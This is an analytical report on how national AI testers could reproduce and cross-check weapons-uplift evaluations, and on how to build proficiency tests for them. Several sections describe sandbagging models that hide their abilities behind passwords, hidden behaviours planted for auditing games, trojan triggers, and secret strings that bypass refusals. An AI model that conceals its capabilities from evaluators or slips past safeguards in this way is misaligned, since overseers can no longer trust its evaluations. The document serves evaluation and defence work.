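Two testers can run the same benchmark and get nearly the same score, but a weapons-uplift assessment involves much more than benchmarks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts misuse tests into automated assessments, red-teaming by experts who play the adversary, and trials that compare how people perform with and without a model. Automated assessments range from multiple-choice questions to agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps. Testers may also attack the model's safeguards, and someone must then judge whether the results cross a threshold. A second laboratory could repeat some of this work in a few days, but other parts would take months and might still give a different answer.

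### Question sets on dual-use knowledge

Testers measure dual-use knowledge, which is useful in both ordinary science and weapons work, with sets of questions, such as why a virology experiment failed. Repeating such an automated test costs little more than the computing time. Most of the money is spent beforehand, on specialists who write the questions and other specialists who answer them to provide a baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses baselines from experts who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

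A second laboratory with the same model, questions and settings should get nearly the same score, as the Singaporean and American institutes did on school maths once they had fixed their software. But testers keep weapons questions secret, so the second laboratory may have to write its own. Suppose two testers each write 200 questions, and the model can answer 60 per cent of all questions of that kind. Their scores could differ by almost 10 percentage points through chance differences in the questions they sampled. One set may also be harder. The testers could estimate the difference in difficulty by running several other models on both sets and exchanging only the scores.

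Many question sets have become too easy. A set is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them, and a weak tester will then report much the same score as a strong one. A set can stop being a useful warning before it is saturated. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Experts averaged 22 per cent on the virology set that Zhang and colleagues used, so a model can beat most of them and still get many questions wrong. But every strong model since then has matched the experts, so that comparison no longer distinguishes between strong models.

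Developers are replacing the old test sets. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model estimates how likely each of 21 unpublished experimental results, supplied by seven academics, was to support a given hypothesis. The test's big advantage is that the model cannot have seen the results in training, but 21 results are too few for a precise score. Another laboratory could repeat the test only if OpenAI shared the results.

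### Long answers and expert graders

Some abilities can't be tested with fixed-answer questions, so testers ask for a long piece of work and have experts grade it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, is one of the largest studies to use such grading. In it, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had help from an unreleased model and others had only a search engine. Experts graded each plan without knowing whether the writer had used the model.

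Reviewing the plans took a lot of expert work. Some participants revised their plans with the model on a second day, which brought the total to about 700 plans. Each plan received four to six reviews, so the 67 experts must have written at least 2,800 reviews. Many states do not have 67 suitable experts.

The experts rated accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale, and the researchers averaged their scores. If two experts differed by three points or more, an additional expert reviewed the plan. The researchers counted an increase of at least one point as uplift if it was statistically significant, so two graders could disagree about a plan by twice that threshold without triggering another review. Averaging over about 45 plans in each group removes much of this noise, but it does not correct for a whole panel's tendency to be harsh or lenient.

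Gupta and colleagues also had two panels estimate the chance that each plan would lead to a successful release of the weapon. One panel had technical expertise, and the other knew how terrorists and criminals operate. For biological plans written or revised with the model, the technical panel's average was 7 per cent and the operational panel's was 25 per cent. For chemical plans the averages were 11 and 23 per cent, and for radiological plans 23 and 25 per cent. The panels know about different obstacles, so they could disagree without either being careless. A second laboratory with a different mix of experts could therefore get a figure three times as high from the same plans.

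The difference in average score between plans written with the model and plans written without it should be easier to reproduce than the scores themselves. A harsh panel marks down both groups, and much of its harshness cancels out when the researchers subtract one average from the other. A foreign laboratory is therefore more likely to confirm a one-point advantage for plans written with the model than a 7 per cent chance that those plans would succeed.

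Grading criteria can also become saturated. The study set a 10 per cent threshold for the share of model-assisted work in which experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level. The shares ranged from 19 to 69 per cent across the four types of weapon, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction no longer distinguishes models from one another.

### Agentic tasks and the effect of elicitation

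Agentic tasks test whether a model can do a piece of work from start to finish. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test that the British institute built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test measures whether an agent can recreate a biological AI tool from the limited information its developers publish. Some developers withhold details partly to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. The GPT-6.2 assessment that Turner describes also included a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms.

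Engineers have to build and debug the environment for such tasks, and long runs use a lot of computing. A second laboratory can skip most of the engineering by borrowing the environment, but it then also gets any faults in it, like the misnamed file in the Network's hacking tasks.

The result also depends on scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on what they return. Scaffolding can make a system more capable than the model alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). It can also produce help that the model alone would have withheld. Two testers who each build their own scaffolding are therefore measuring different systems, and the tester with the better engineers will probably report the more dangerous system.

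Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how much a model's apparent ability depends on who is using it. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices who could consult several models averaged 25 per cent, while the best model working alone scored 49 per cent. On another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, the figures were 42 and 61 per cent. The novices failed to get, or to use, answers that the models gave the researchers in response to plain prompts without worked examples.

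On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark, the novices scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent. A few participants had found some of the questions online, so this result may overstate how well the novices did.

### Tests of safeguards

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get help that the model is supposed to refuse. It mainly requires the time of skilled attackers. If they find a way past the safeguards, a second laboratory can check it by sending the same prompts, as long as the developer hasn't fixed the weakness. If they find nothing, a repeat is much less informative, because both teams may have missed the same weakness.

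*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that, in simulated attacks, the instructions given to attackers affected the success rate nearly as much as the choice of model to attack. Two institutes that write their own instructions should therefore expect different success rates even if their attackers are equally good.

The laboratories also have to test the same version with the same safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Safeguards can also change after release. In August 2026 Anthropic wanted to widen access to an earlier version, Fable 5, partly by improving the classifiers that filter biology requests. A foreign institute that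 tested Fable 5 after such a change could get a different result from one that tested it before, even though the underlying model was the same.

### Trials with human participants

Controlled trials measure uplift most directly. The largest one in a laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while AI tools were blocked for the rest. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, which comes to about 22,600 hours across the group.

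In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 57 novices worked on tasks done entirely on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. A much smaller laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet. It had ten participants, according to Gupta and colleagues.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
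|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI tools | Completed three core laboratory tasks: 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without language models | Accuracy on eight computer-based task sets: over 17% with models, about 5% without | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little relevant training | Search engine | Experts' ratings of written plans | Uplift for radiological plans only; significance tests, no interval |
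| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 novices | Internet only | Success in a laboratory procedure | Results leaned towards the model group; too few people for significance |

A risk ratio is the success rate with the models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference. An odds ratio divides the odds of success in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the odds ratio. Assisted novices were about three and a half times as accurate as unassisted ones.

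Participants in Hong's and Zhang's trials used many of the same mid-2025 models. If two governments had each relied on a different one of these trials, one would have reported no detectable uplift and the other a large uplift. The results are compatible, because answering questions about biology is different from growing cells. But a laboratory's choice of tasks could determine what it finds.

### How far two honest trials could differ

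Imagine that two laboratories each repeat a trial with the same model, tasks and number of people. The published confidence interval gives a rough estimate of how far apart their results could be. In about 95 per cent of such pairs, the larger ratio would exceed the smaller by no more than this factor:

factor = (upper limit / lower limit)^(1/√2)

By chance alone, two laboratories' estimates of Hong and colleagues' main result could differ by a factor of (2.62/0.24)^0.71, or about 5.4. If the models made no difference, one laboratory could find that they more than doubled the success rate and the other that they more than halved it. The interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is this wide because only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. For Zhang and colleagues' result the factor is about 2, so one laboratory might report an odds ratio of 3.0 and the other 5.8. Both would find uplift,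 but they could disagree about whether it crossed a threshold such as 4.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success. Two such trials would both detect the model 13 per cent of the time and both miss it 41 per cent of the time. In the remaining 46 per cent, one laboratory would report uplift and the other would not, even if neither made a mistake.

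The researchers got a more precise estimate by combining all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated effect on a typical task was 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the same rough calculation, two such estimates could differ by a factor of 2.4. But the team chose this analysis after the study, and another laboratory might reasonably have chosen a different model.

Smaller trials are even less reliable. Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to ten people in each condition. The trial found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, with no uncertainty intervals. With so few people, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

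Besides the problem of chance, two laboratories can disagree about the results of the same trial even when they have complete records. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the records of Hong's trial to re-examine one step, in which participants chose their materials. The original analysis had counted four people in the model group as failing this step, because it credited anyone whose request included the right materials, including many who had also requested wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks for what people had actually used in their last attempt, the number of failures rose to 27.

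An exact repeat may also be impossible by the time another country is ready to try one. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during Hong's trial, and participants were free to use them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models don't, and performed much worse with poor prompts. A new trial might find more uplift simply because the models have improved.

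### Why the final judgement is hardest to test

Two testers with the same statistical skill can accept the same measurements and still reach different findings, because they disagree about which error is worse. Suppose both accept Hong and colleagues' risk ratio of 0.79 and its interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A tester who reports uplift only if there is good evidence of it will report none, because the interval includes 1. A tester who clears a model only if the evidence rules out a doubling of the success rate will refuse to clear this one, because the interval extends past 2.

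Countries may also assume different threats. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no scientific training from most of their study, because they could not act on the model's advice. They also excluded people with more advanced training, who they thought could already plan an attack without the model. A government that worries more about a trained chemist would learn little from the result.

Experts also disagree about how much practical inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. A tester who agrees with them would probably worry about Zhang and colleagues' results on computer-based tasks, while one who thinks hands-on skill is the main obstacle would find Hong and colleagues' results more reassuring.

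Even the rule for combining scores can change a verdict. Gupta and colleagues asked a technical panel and an operational panel how likely each plan was to cause mass casualties, then compared the lower of the two averages with a threshold based on past plots. For biological plans, the technical panel's average was 2.6 per cent and the operational panel's was 19.6 per cent. The threshold was 4 per cent, so the model stayed below it. If the researchers had used the mean of the two averages, 11.1 per cent, the model would have been well above the threshold.

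Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. Anthropic reached the second conclusion partly because Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Another tester could observe the same weaknesses and consider them minor. The threshold can also change, as it did when Anthropic updated its definition for novel weapons in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

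Finally, states can disagree about what the ban covers. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and relied on safeguards to prevent this. A state that bans dangerous capability would have to reject the model on that evidence, but a state that bans dangerous products could allow it if the safeguards held.

### What an organiser could test now

Question sets are ready for a proficiency test that covers only how well testers run and mark them. The organiser could choose an open model and harmless science questions, fix the settings, and run the test many times to establish the expected score. This would be the assigned value, and any tester too far from it would fail. To test grading, the organiser could also send out long answers, some with deliberate errors, that a panel had already graded. Agentic tasks could work in the same way if software can check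 the result and everyone uses the same scaffolding. None of this would test elicitation, for which the organiser needs a model whose hidden ability it already knows.

Nobody knows what score testers should get when they elicit a commercial model's abilities however they like, attack its safeguards, or have their own experts grade new work. These parts suit a comparison in which every institute examines the same version in the same week. The comparison can still be useful without a correct score if one tester finds a dangerous ability that the others missed.

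Human trials suit neither, because they cost too much to repeat regularly and chance alone can give two trials opposite results. States would do better to jointly fund one large trial and each analyse the data. With ten times as many participants as Hong's and the same low success rate, such a trial could estimate the risk ratio to within a factor of about 1.5, instead of 3.3.

The final judgement has no correct value against which an organiser could score laboratories, and averaging governments' attitudes to risk would not produce one. An organiser could instead give testers invented results, a stated threat and a fixed threshold, and check whether their conclusions follow from these. Governments would still have to agree on the threat and the threshold, or accept that a foreign laboratory has answered a slightly different question from their own.

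## What could serve as a test sample with a known answer for AI testers?

A chemist preparing an OPCW test adds a weighed amount of a chemical to a sample and records what it was. Nobody can prepare a model with a known amount of weapons uplift, because uplift also depends on the user, and even large trials have measured it only roughly. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that benchmark results are inferences rather than direct measurements, since a score is evidence of capability only if the tester already has a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

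Because the true uplift of a commercial model is unknown, the organiser of a proficiency test can instead make a sample by changing a model and recording the change. If it teaches the model a new subject, hides one of its abilities or weakens a safeguard, it knows that one fact about the model and can check whether testers find it. Safety researchers already build such models, which they call model organisms, to try out their own methods. Nobody appears to have used them to grade national testers yet.

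### Invented knowledge

The simplest test item would be a model trained on a harmless subject that the organiser has made up. For example, the organiser could write a few thousand pages about a fictional dye, covering its ingredients, the order of the steps and the usual mistakes, and train a model on them. Testers would have to determine whether the model could guide someone through making the dye. The organiser would know the correct answers because it invented the subject, and the model could not have learned it anywhere else.

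Researchers already do parts of this. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes TOFU, a set of questions about authors who don't exist, which researchers use to study how to make models forget. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implant made-up facts by training models on detailed accounts of a world in which the facts are true. They distinguish claims that a model could easily accept, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group, from claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. An organiser should mostly use claims that a model could easily accept, and would still have to question the trained model many times to confirm that it had learned the subject.

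An item like this tests whether a tester asks the right questions and scores the answers correctly. It is a fairly weak stand-in for a weapons assessment, because there the relevant knowledge is scattered through ordinary science and most models have some of it. Its big advantage is that the internet contains nothing about the dye, so if novices with the model can explain how to make it and novices with only a search engine can't, the model must be responsible. An organiser could therefore use invented knowledge to check whether a tester can run a small human uplift study, which would be hard with the other kinds of item.

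### Pairs of models with and without the knowledge

An organiser who wants real science in the test can train two models that differ only in their training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, working at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, all with the same design and the same amount of text. They trained one on ordinary text and others on the same kind of text after a filter had removed documents on dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

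The unfiltered model answered about half of a public set of four-choice questions on dual-use biology correctly, where guessing would get 25 per cent. In a proficiency test, participants could receive both models under code names and report which one has the dual-use biology knowledge. The organiser would know which model should score higher, though not how much uplift either gives, so it could mark the reverse ranking as an error.

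The filtered model would make an unusually good blank. Most methods of removing knowledge from a finished model fail after a few hundred steps of further training, so a skilled tester could restore the knowledge and then fail the test for reporting it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the kind of biology text that had been filtered out of their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that these models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them, such as through a search tool. The organiser would have to specify whether testers may connect the model to the internet, because the right answer could depend on it.

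These models are public, so testers could recognise them. They are also small, and their makers did not train them to hold a conversation. Building a new pair would normally mean training two models from scratch, but one training run may be enough. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes techniques that concentrate knowledge of a dual-use subject in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part to get a second model without the knowledge.

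### Models that hide what they can do

An organiser can check for weak elicitation by sending testers a model that performs below its ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses models that do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser measures the model's ability with the password, and that score becomes the assigned value. Testers then try to get as close to that score as they can without the password.

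The nearest thing to a proficiency test of this kind is an exercise by AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities during evaluation. Two were sandbagging, and to qualify, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. The other three were blanks, and none was allowed to score more than 5 points below the model it was made from.

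The preparers deliberately made the blanks confusing. One switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and another used too many double negatives. A third, called Yew, was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing suspiciously badly. One of the two sandbaggers, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its "password" was a small change in the prompt's indentation.

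In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could question the models and study their internal activity, but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They correctly flagged Oak but also flagged all three blanks, and said they were confident that only Cedar should be deployed. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They correctly flagged Cedar and cleared one blank, but reversed their correct verdict on Oak. That left them with two of five right, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

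Training on a single correct example was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance. It also raised the scores of some blanks, so an improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less in a weapons assessment than it did in the exercise, because a state mainly needs to know what the model can do. A tester who recovers the ability has established that, even without knowing why the model had underperformed. A proficiency test could therefore grade testers only on the score they get the model to reach.

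The organiser has to make the hidden ability hard enough to find. Password-locked models often reveal it after a little further training, and then almost every tester passes. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a useful model. It should withhold only what its overseer would also miss, keep withholding when testers press it, and still have the knowledge. The paper's models look for security flaws in computer code. The original model found about 71 per cent of the hard flaws, and a weaker model, standing in for the overseer, found about 8 per cent. The researchers confirmed that the prepared model still knew about the flaws by reading its private reasoning, which the testers could not see. Their best version resisted repeated prompting and, in part, further training.

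Difficulty also depends on how the organiser makes the item. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate them. With its best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in up to 87 per cent of runs when the models had learned it from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. An organiser would need to try every item on a few experienced testers first, because otherwise testers might pass only because the items were easy.

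Hidden-ability items come closest to the real task, but they are still artificial. When a commercial model underperforms, the cause is usually that the tester wrote a poor prompt or gave it the wrong tools, and no password would reveal its full score. Testers may also lack the access that worked best in Taylor's exercise. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its replies. A tester could do well on a prepared model by training it but be unable to train a large developer's next product, so the test should include some models that participants may only question.

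### Planted weaknesses in safeguards

The organiser could also send a model that refuses harmful requests but has a known gap in its defences. For the contest described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) planted a secret string of text in each of several models. Adding the string to any prompt made the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and contestants had to find the string. An organiser could make such a model safe to send out by having it withhold something harmless, such as the recipe for the invented dye.

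This tests how well attackers search. It has no proper blank, because nobody can show that a model's safeguards have no weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that flaws frequently escape red teams, especially those with limited access or resources, so a failure to find any does not mean that the risk is low. False positives are not much of a problem, since a tester can prove a claimed gap by sending the prompt. If a tester finds a gap that the organiser did not plant, the organiser should probably accept the finding as correct but give no points for it, as the OPCW does with impurities.

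A real product's safeguards also include filters outside the model and staff who watch for misuse. A planted string says little about those.

### Transcripts for grading

An organiser can test how well testers judge a model's answers without sending them a model. It would send recorded answers, some correct, some with deliberate errors and some that only look dangerous, and compare the testers' grades with its answer key. Transcripts are cheap, every tester receives the same ones, and a test can include hundreds.

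Any such test should include a few refusals that quote the harmful phrase from the request, because they would expose a tester that relied on a simple automated scorer. In *Agentic Security* (2026), an automated scorer reported many successful attacks on a model's safeguards, but most were refusals of this kind. Simple scorers of this type catch about 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly flag about 30 per cent of harmless replies. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed, such a scorer flags 9 real successes and 27 harmless replies, so only a quarter of the replies it flags are real successes.

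Answers known to be correct can also serve as blanks. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes checking AI graders with one sample that contains known errors and one that experts have verified. In a small organic chemistry demonstration, the grader missed two of the planted errors until it had to recheck, and it raised speculative concerns about the verified sample. In another case, it noticed a unit error but got the corrected calculation wrong. The demonstration used single runs, so it provides little evidence of how often these failures occur.

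Transcripts test how well a grader judges answers that someone else got out of the model. They also work only where experts agree on the right grade. The chemistry in them would have to be harmless, and a grader who can spot a missing step in making a dye may not spot one in making a nerve agent.

### Making and sending the items

Every participant in an OPCW test receives the same stable sample. The AI equivalent is a file of fixed weights, with the software and settings needed to run it. An online service is less suitable because the company running it can change the model during the test. Fixed weights still do not guarantee identical behaviour. NAAIMES warns that replies can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because of how a provider groups requests. In Taylor's exercise, the preparers dropped a noughts-and-crosses task for two models because many runs timed out, which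 made tests long or made results differ between machines with different computing resources. An organiser should run each item on several kinds of machine beforehand and allow for the differences when setting the pass mark.

Disguising a test item's origin is harder with models than with chemicals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had given extra training for particular purposes. An automated investigator could often work out the purpose of that training by comparing a model's internal activity with that of the original model. Some specially trained models can be recognized from their replies alone. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that 15.2 per cent of 18,584 replies from a set of AuditBench models mentioned the fictional AI system or company in their training documents,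 often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. One of AuditBench's creators replied that these were secondary models and that the study's core results came from a different set.

A tester who notices such a leak has learned how the organiser works but has not shown skill at elicitation. The remedy in *Narrow Finetuning* is to mix in as much unrelated training text as possible. The organiser should also give blanks the same kind of extra training on irrelevant material, so that signs of tampering don't reveal the answer. Taylor and colleagues forbade participants to work out which original models the items came from, but rival governments would probably need a stronger safeguard than a promise not to try.

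The test also needs a deadline. The OPCW allows 15 days, while Taylor's testers had a limited number of working hours and ran out. They never trained Yew, and later analysis suggests that with more time they would have cleared it and caught Oak. A limit in days favours large institutes, which can assign more people, but a limit in hours is hard for outsiders to check. The best compromise may be a limit in days with a public estimate of the hours used.

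Participants should get credit only for findings they can support. Taylor's testers had to give a written case for each accusation, and a referee had to rate its clarity at least 4 out of 7. An AI tester could instead submit the prompts, settings and replies behind a finding, so the organiser could repeat the result. A tester who reports that a model has no hidden ability should include a full record of what they tried. The test should also copy the OPCW's rule that a laboratory fails if it doesn't return its results, unless it announces its withdrawal before the test ends and has a satisfactory explanation. Without this rule, a tester who was doing badly could quietly drop out.

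### Should one false alarm mean failure?

The OPCW's rule that one false positive means failure would be harder to defend for AI testers, partly because their blank samples are less certain to be blank. A chemist can check that water contains no nerve agent, but even if an organiser checks that a model has no planted ability, the model may have picked up a similar one by itself.

The largest blind test of prepared models ran into this problem. Starting in 2020, the American intelligence research agency IARPA funded teams to write software that detects trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. NIST graded the software. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them clean. False positives were a persistent difficulty. Some clean models had learned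 misleading shortcuts during training, such as associating cows with grass, and these could look just like planted triggers.

Automatically failing a tester for reporting a capability in a blank could therefore punish a correct finding. The organiser could let participants appeal by demonstration, and should remove the item from the scoring if a tester can make the "blank" do what they reported.

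A miss may also harm a state more than a false alarm. But if false alarms carried no penalty, a tester could pass by calling every model dangerous. The table compares two rules for an invented test with three blanks and four models that have a hidden ability.

| Tester | Finds a hidden ability | Accuses a blank | Chance of passing if no false alarms and at most one miss | Chance of passing if no misses and at most one false alarm |
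|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-cautious | 99% of the time | 30% of the time | 34% | 75% |
| Lenient | 70% of the time | 1% of the time | 63% | 24% |

The first rule resembles the OPCW's and favours the lenient tester. A state that bans weapons uplift would surely prefer an over-cautious tester, so it should want a rule closer to the second. Developers, whom false alarms harm most, might disagree. Whichever rule the organiser chooses, it should publish misses and false alarms separately so that a state that weighs them differently can apply its own rule to the same results.

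### How much a small test can show

Prepared models take a lot of work to make and to examine, so a test would probably include only a handful. This leaves much to chance. Suppose a test has seven models and a tester classifies each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chances of getting all seven right, or at least six, are:

all seven = p⁷

at least six = p⁷ + 7p⁶(1 − p)

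A tester who is right 90 per cent of the time gets all seven right only 48 per cent of the time, so requiring a perfect score fails good testers more often than it passes them. A tester who is right 70 per cent of the time gets a perfect score 8 per cent of the time. If the organiser allows one mistake, the good tester's chance of passing rises to 85 per cent, but the weaker tester's also rises, to 33 per cent.

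The organiser can solve this problem by adding up results over several rounds. With a total of 21 models over three rounds and three mistakes allowed overall, the good tester still passes 85 per cent of the time, while the weaker one passes only 9 per cent. The OPCW also looks at three tests together before it designates a laboratory. AI testers would have to wait a year or more for a meaningful result, unless the organiser could run rounds more often.

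A perfect score on seven models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a tester who is wrong 35 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. To rule out an error rate of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need 29 correct answers in a row.

All of these figures assume that each model is an independent challenge, which may be too optimistic. Suppose a tester's method works against 70 per cent of the ways a model can hide an ability. If all seven models hide it in the same way, the method will work on all of them or none, so the tester has a 70 per cent chance of a perfect score instead of 8 per cent. Seven models that each hide an ability in a different way are a far better test than 20 that all hide it in the same way. Transcripts can add more test items with little effort, but the organiser should score them separately from the models. Otherwise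 a tester who grades transcripts well could make up for being unable to elicit any hidden abilities.

### Collusion, practice and ageing

Two institutes that work together every week could easily compare answers, especially if both have the same seven files. An organiser who has matched pairs can make copying risky by giving testers different sets. One tester's Model 3 might have the hidden ability while another's is the blank, so anyone who copied that answer would get it wrong. Testers could still compare the files themselves, and the organiser would have to show that the different sets were equally difficult. Testers that collude should also fail outright, as they would under the OPCW's biomedical scheme.

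NIST kept its test models secret by having teams send in their software, which ran on isolated machines without internet access. This suits automated detectors better than national testers, whose staff need to explore a model and change their approach as they go. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot that may be a better guide. Singapore's institute and the auditing organisation AVERI tested a Gemini model inside secure hardware. They could not see its weights, and its developer, Google DeepMind, could not see their prompts or the replies. In a proficiency test, this arrangement could stop participants from copying the items and stop the organiser, who may work for a rival government, from learning the participants' methods. It would be less suitable for items that testers need to take apart or retrain.

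Even when test items are kept secret, testers can prepare for the kind they expect. Reese and colleagues found that detection software often adapted too closely to the models in a particular round. In one round with language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores, but when the evaluators tried them on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In a similar check on an earlier round, most detectors' scores dropped only slightly. To guard against this problem, an organiser could include in every round at least one item made by a method it has never used before.

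Items also go out of date as testers' tools improve. When AuditBench came out in February 2026, the best tool identified the hidden behaviour in 58 per cent of runs. By the middle of the year, researchers commenting on Arcadia Alignment's post reported 73 per cent with a new tool, which they said left little room for improvement on the models trained on documents. Testers can easily practise on AuditBench because it is public, but even a secret item can probably be used for only one round, because everyone who has examined it knows the answer. Publishing the items after each round would at least give new institutes material to learn from.

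The organiser would therefore have to keep making new models, and larger ones as commercial models grow. NIST's experience suggests this will be difficult. One of its image recognition rounds in 2020 used 1,584 models. For a language model round in 2024, it trained 209 models and used 24. No model in the programme had more than 9 billion parameters.

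## What would disagreement between national testers reveal?

An organiser can score testers on a prepared model because it knows what it put in. A commercial model has no known correct result, so if national testers disagree about one, they have to work out who is right from the disagreement itself.

In an invented example, five testers give the same model the same 200 questions and report that it answered 60, 61, 62, 63 and 81 per cent correctly. The organiser uses the median, 62, as the assigned value and sets the standard deviation for assessment at 5 points. A result's z score is its distance from the assigned value divided by that standard deviation. The last tester's z score is (81 − 62)/5 = 3.8, so that tester fails.

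The organiser then reads that tester's transcripts and finds that the model did answer 162 of the 200 questions correctly. The other four testers had set a short limit on reply length, which cut off many replies before the answer. Because the model can score 81%, that is the better reference value, and the verdicts reverse.

| Tester | Per cent correct | z with 62 as the assigned value | z with 81 as the assigned value |
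|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −0.4 | −4.2 |
| B | 61 | −0.2 | −4.0 |
| C | 62 | 0 | −3.8 |
| D | 63 | 0.2 | −3.6 |
| E | 81 | 3.8 | 0 |

Similarly, OpenAI published a score of 62.4 per cent for its open model gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, but the model scored only 26 per cent on the benchmark's public leaderboard. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that the posted logs show the model trying 860 times to use an editing tool that the testing software did not provide. When Mavrin gave a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, the tools and message format it had learned in training, it scored 60.4 per cent, almost the same as OpenAI's published 60.7.

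Missing tools are a likely explanation for the larger model's 36-point gap, but Mavrin did not rerun the model to confirm this. If four governments had tested that model with the leaderboard's software, they would probably have agreed on a figure near 26 and suspected OpenAI of exaggerating.

### Why the majority can be wrong

Chemists often rely on a consensus, with good reason. Thompson, in *On matrix reference materials characterised by proficiency test*, treats each laboratory's result as the true value plus three errors: a bias common to all laboratories, a bias of its own and random variation. With many laboratories, the last two largely average out, but the common bias remains, and chemists can't determine its size from the results. Thompson argues that they can treat it as zero if they have removed the sources of bias they know about and if methods based on different physical principles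 give the same answer.

The laboratories' consensus often works as a reference value. *Determining Moisture Content in Milk Powder* describes a proficiency test in which the consensus differed from independent reference values by an average of 0.07 grams of water per 100 grams of powder. That is less than the variation expected when one laboratory repeats the measurement.

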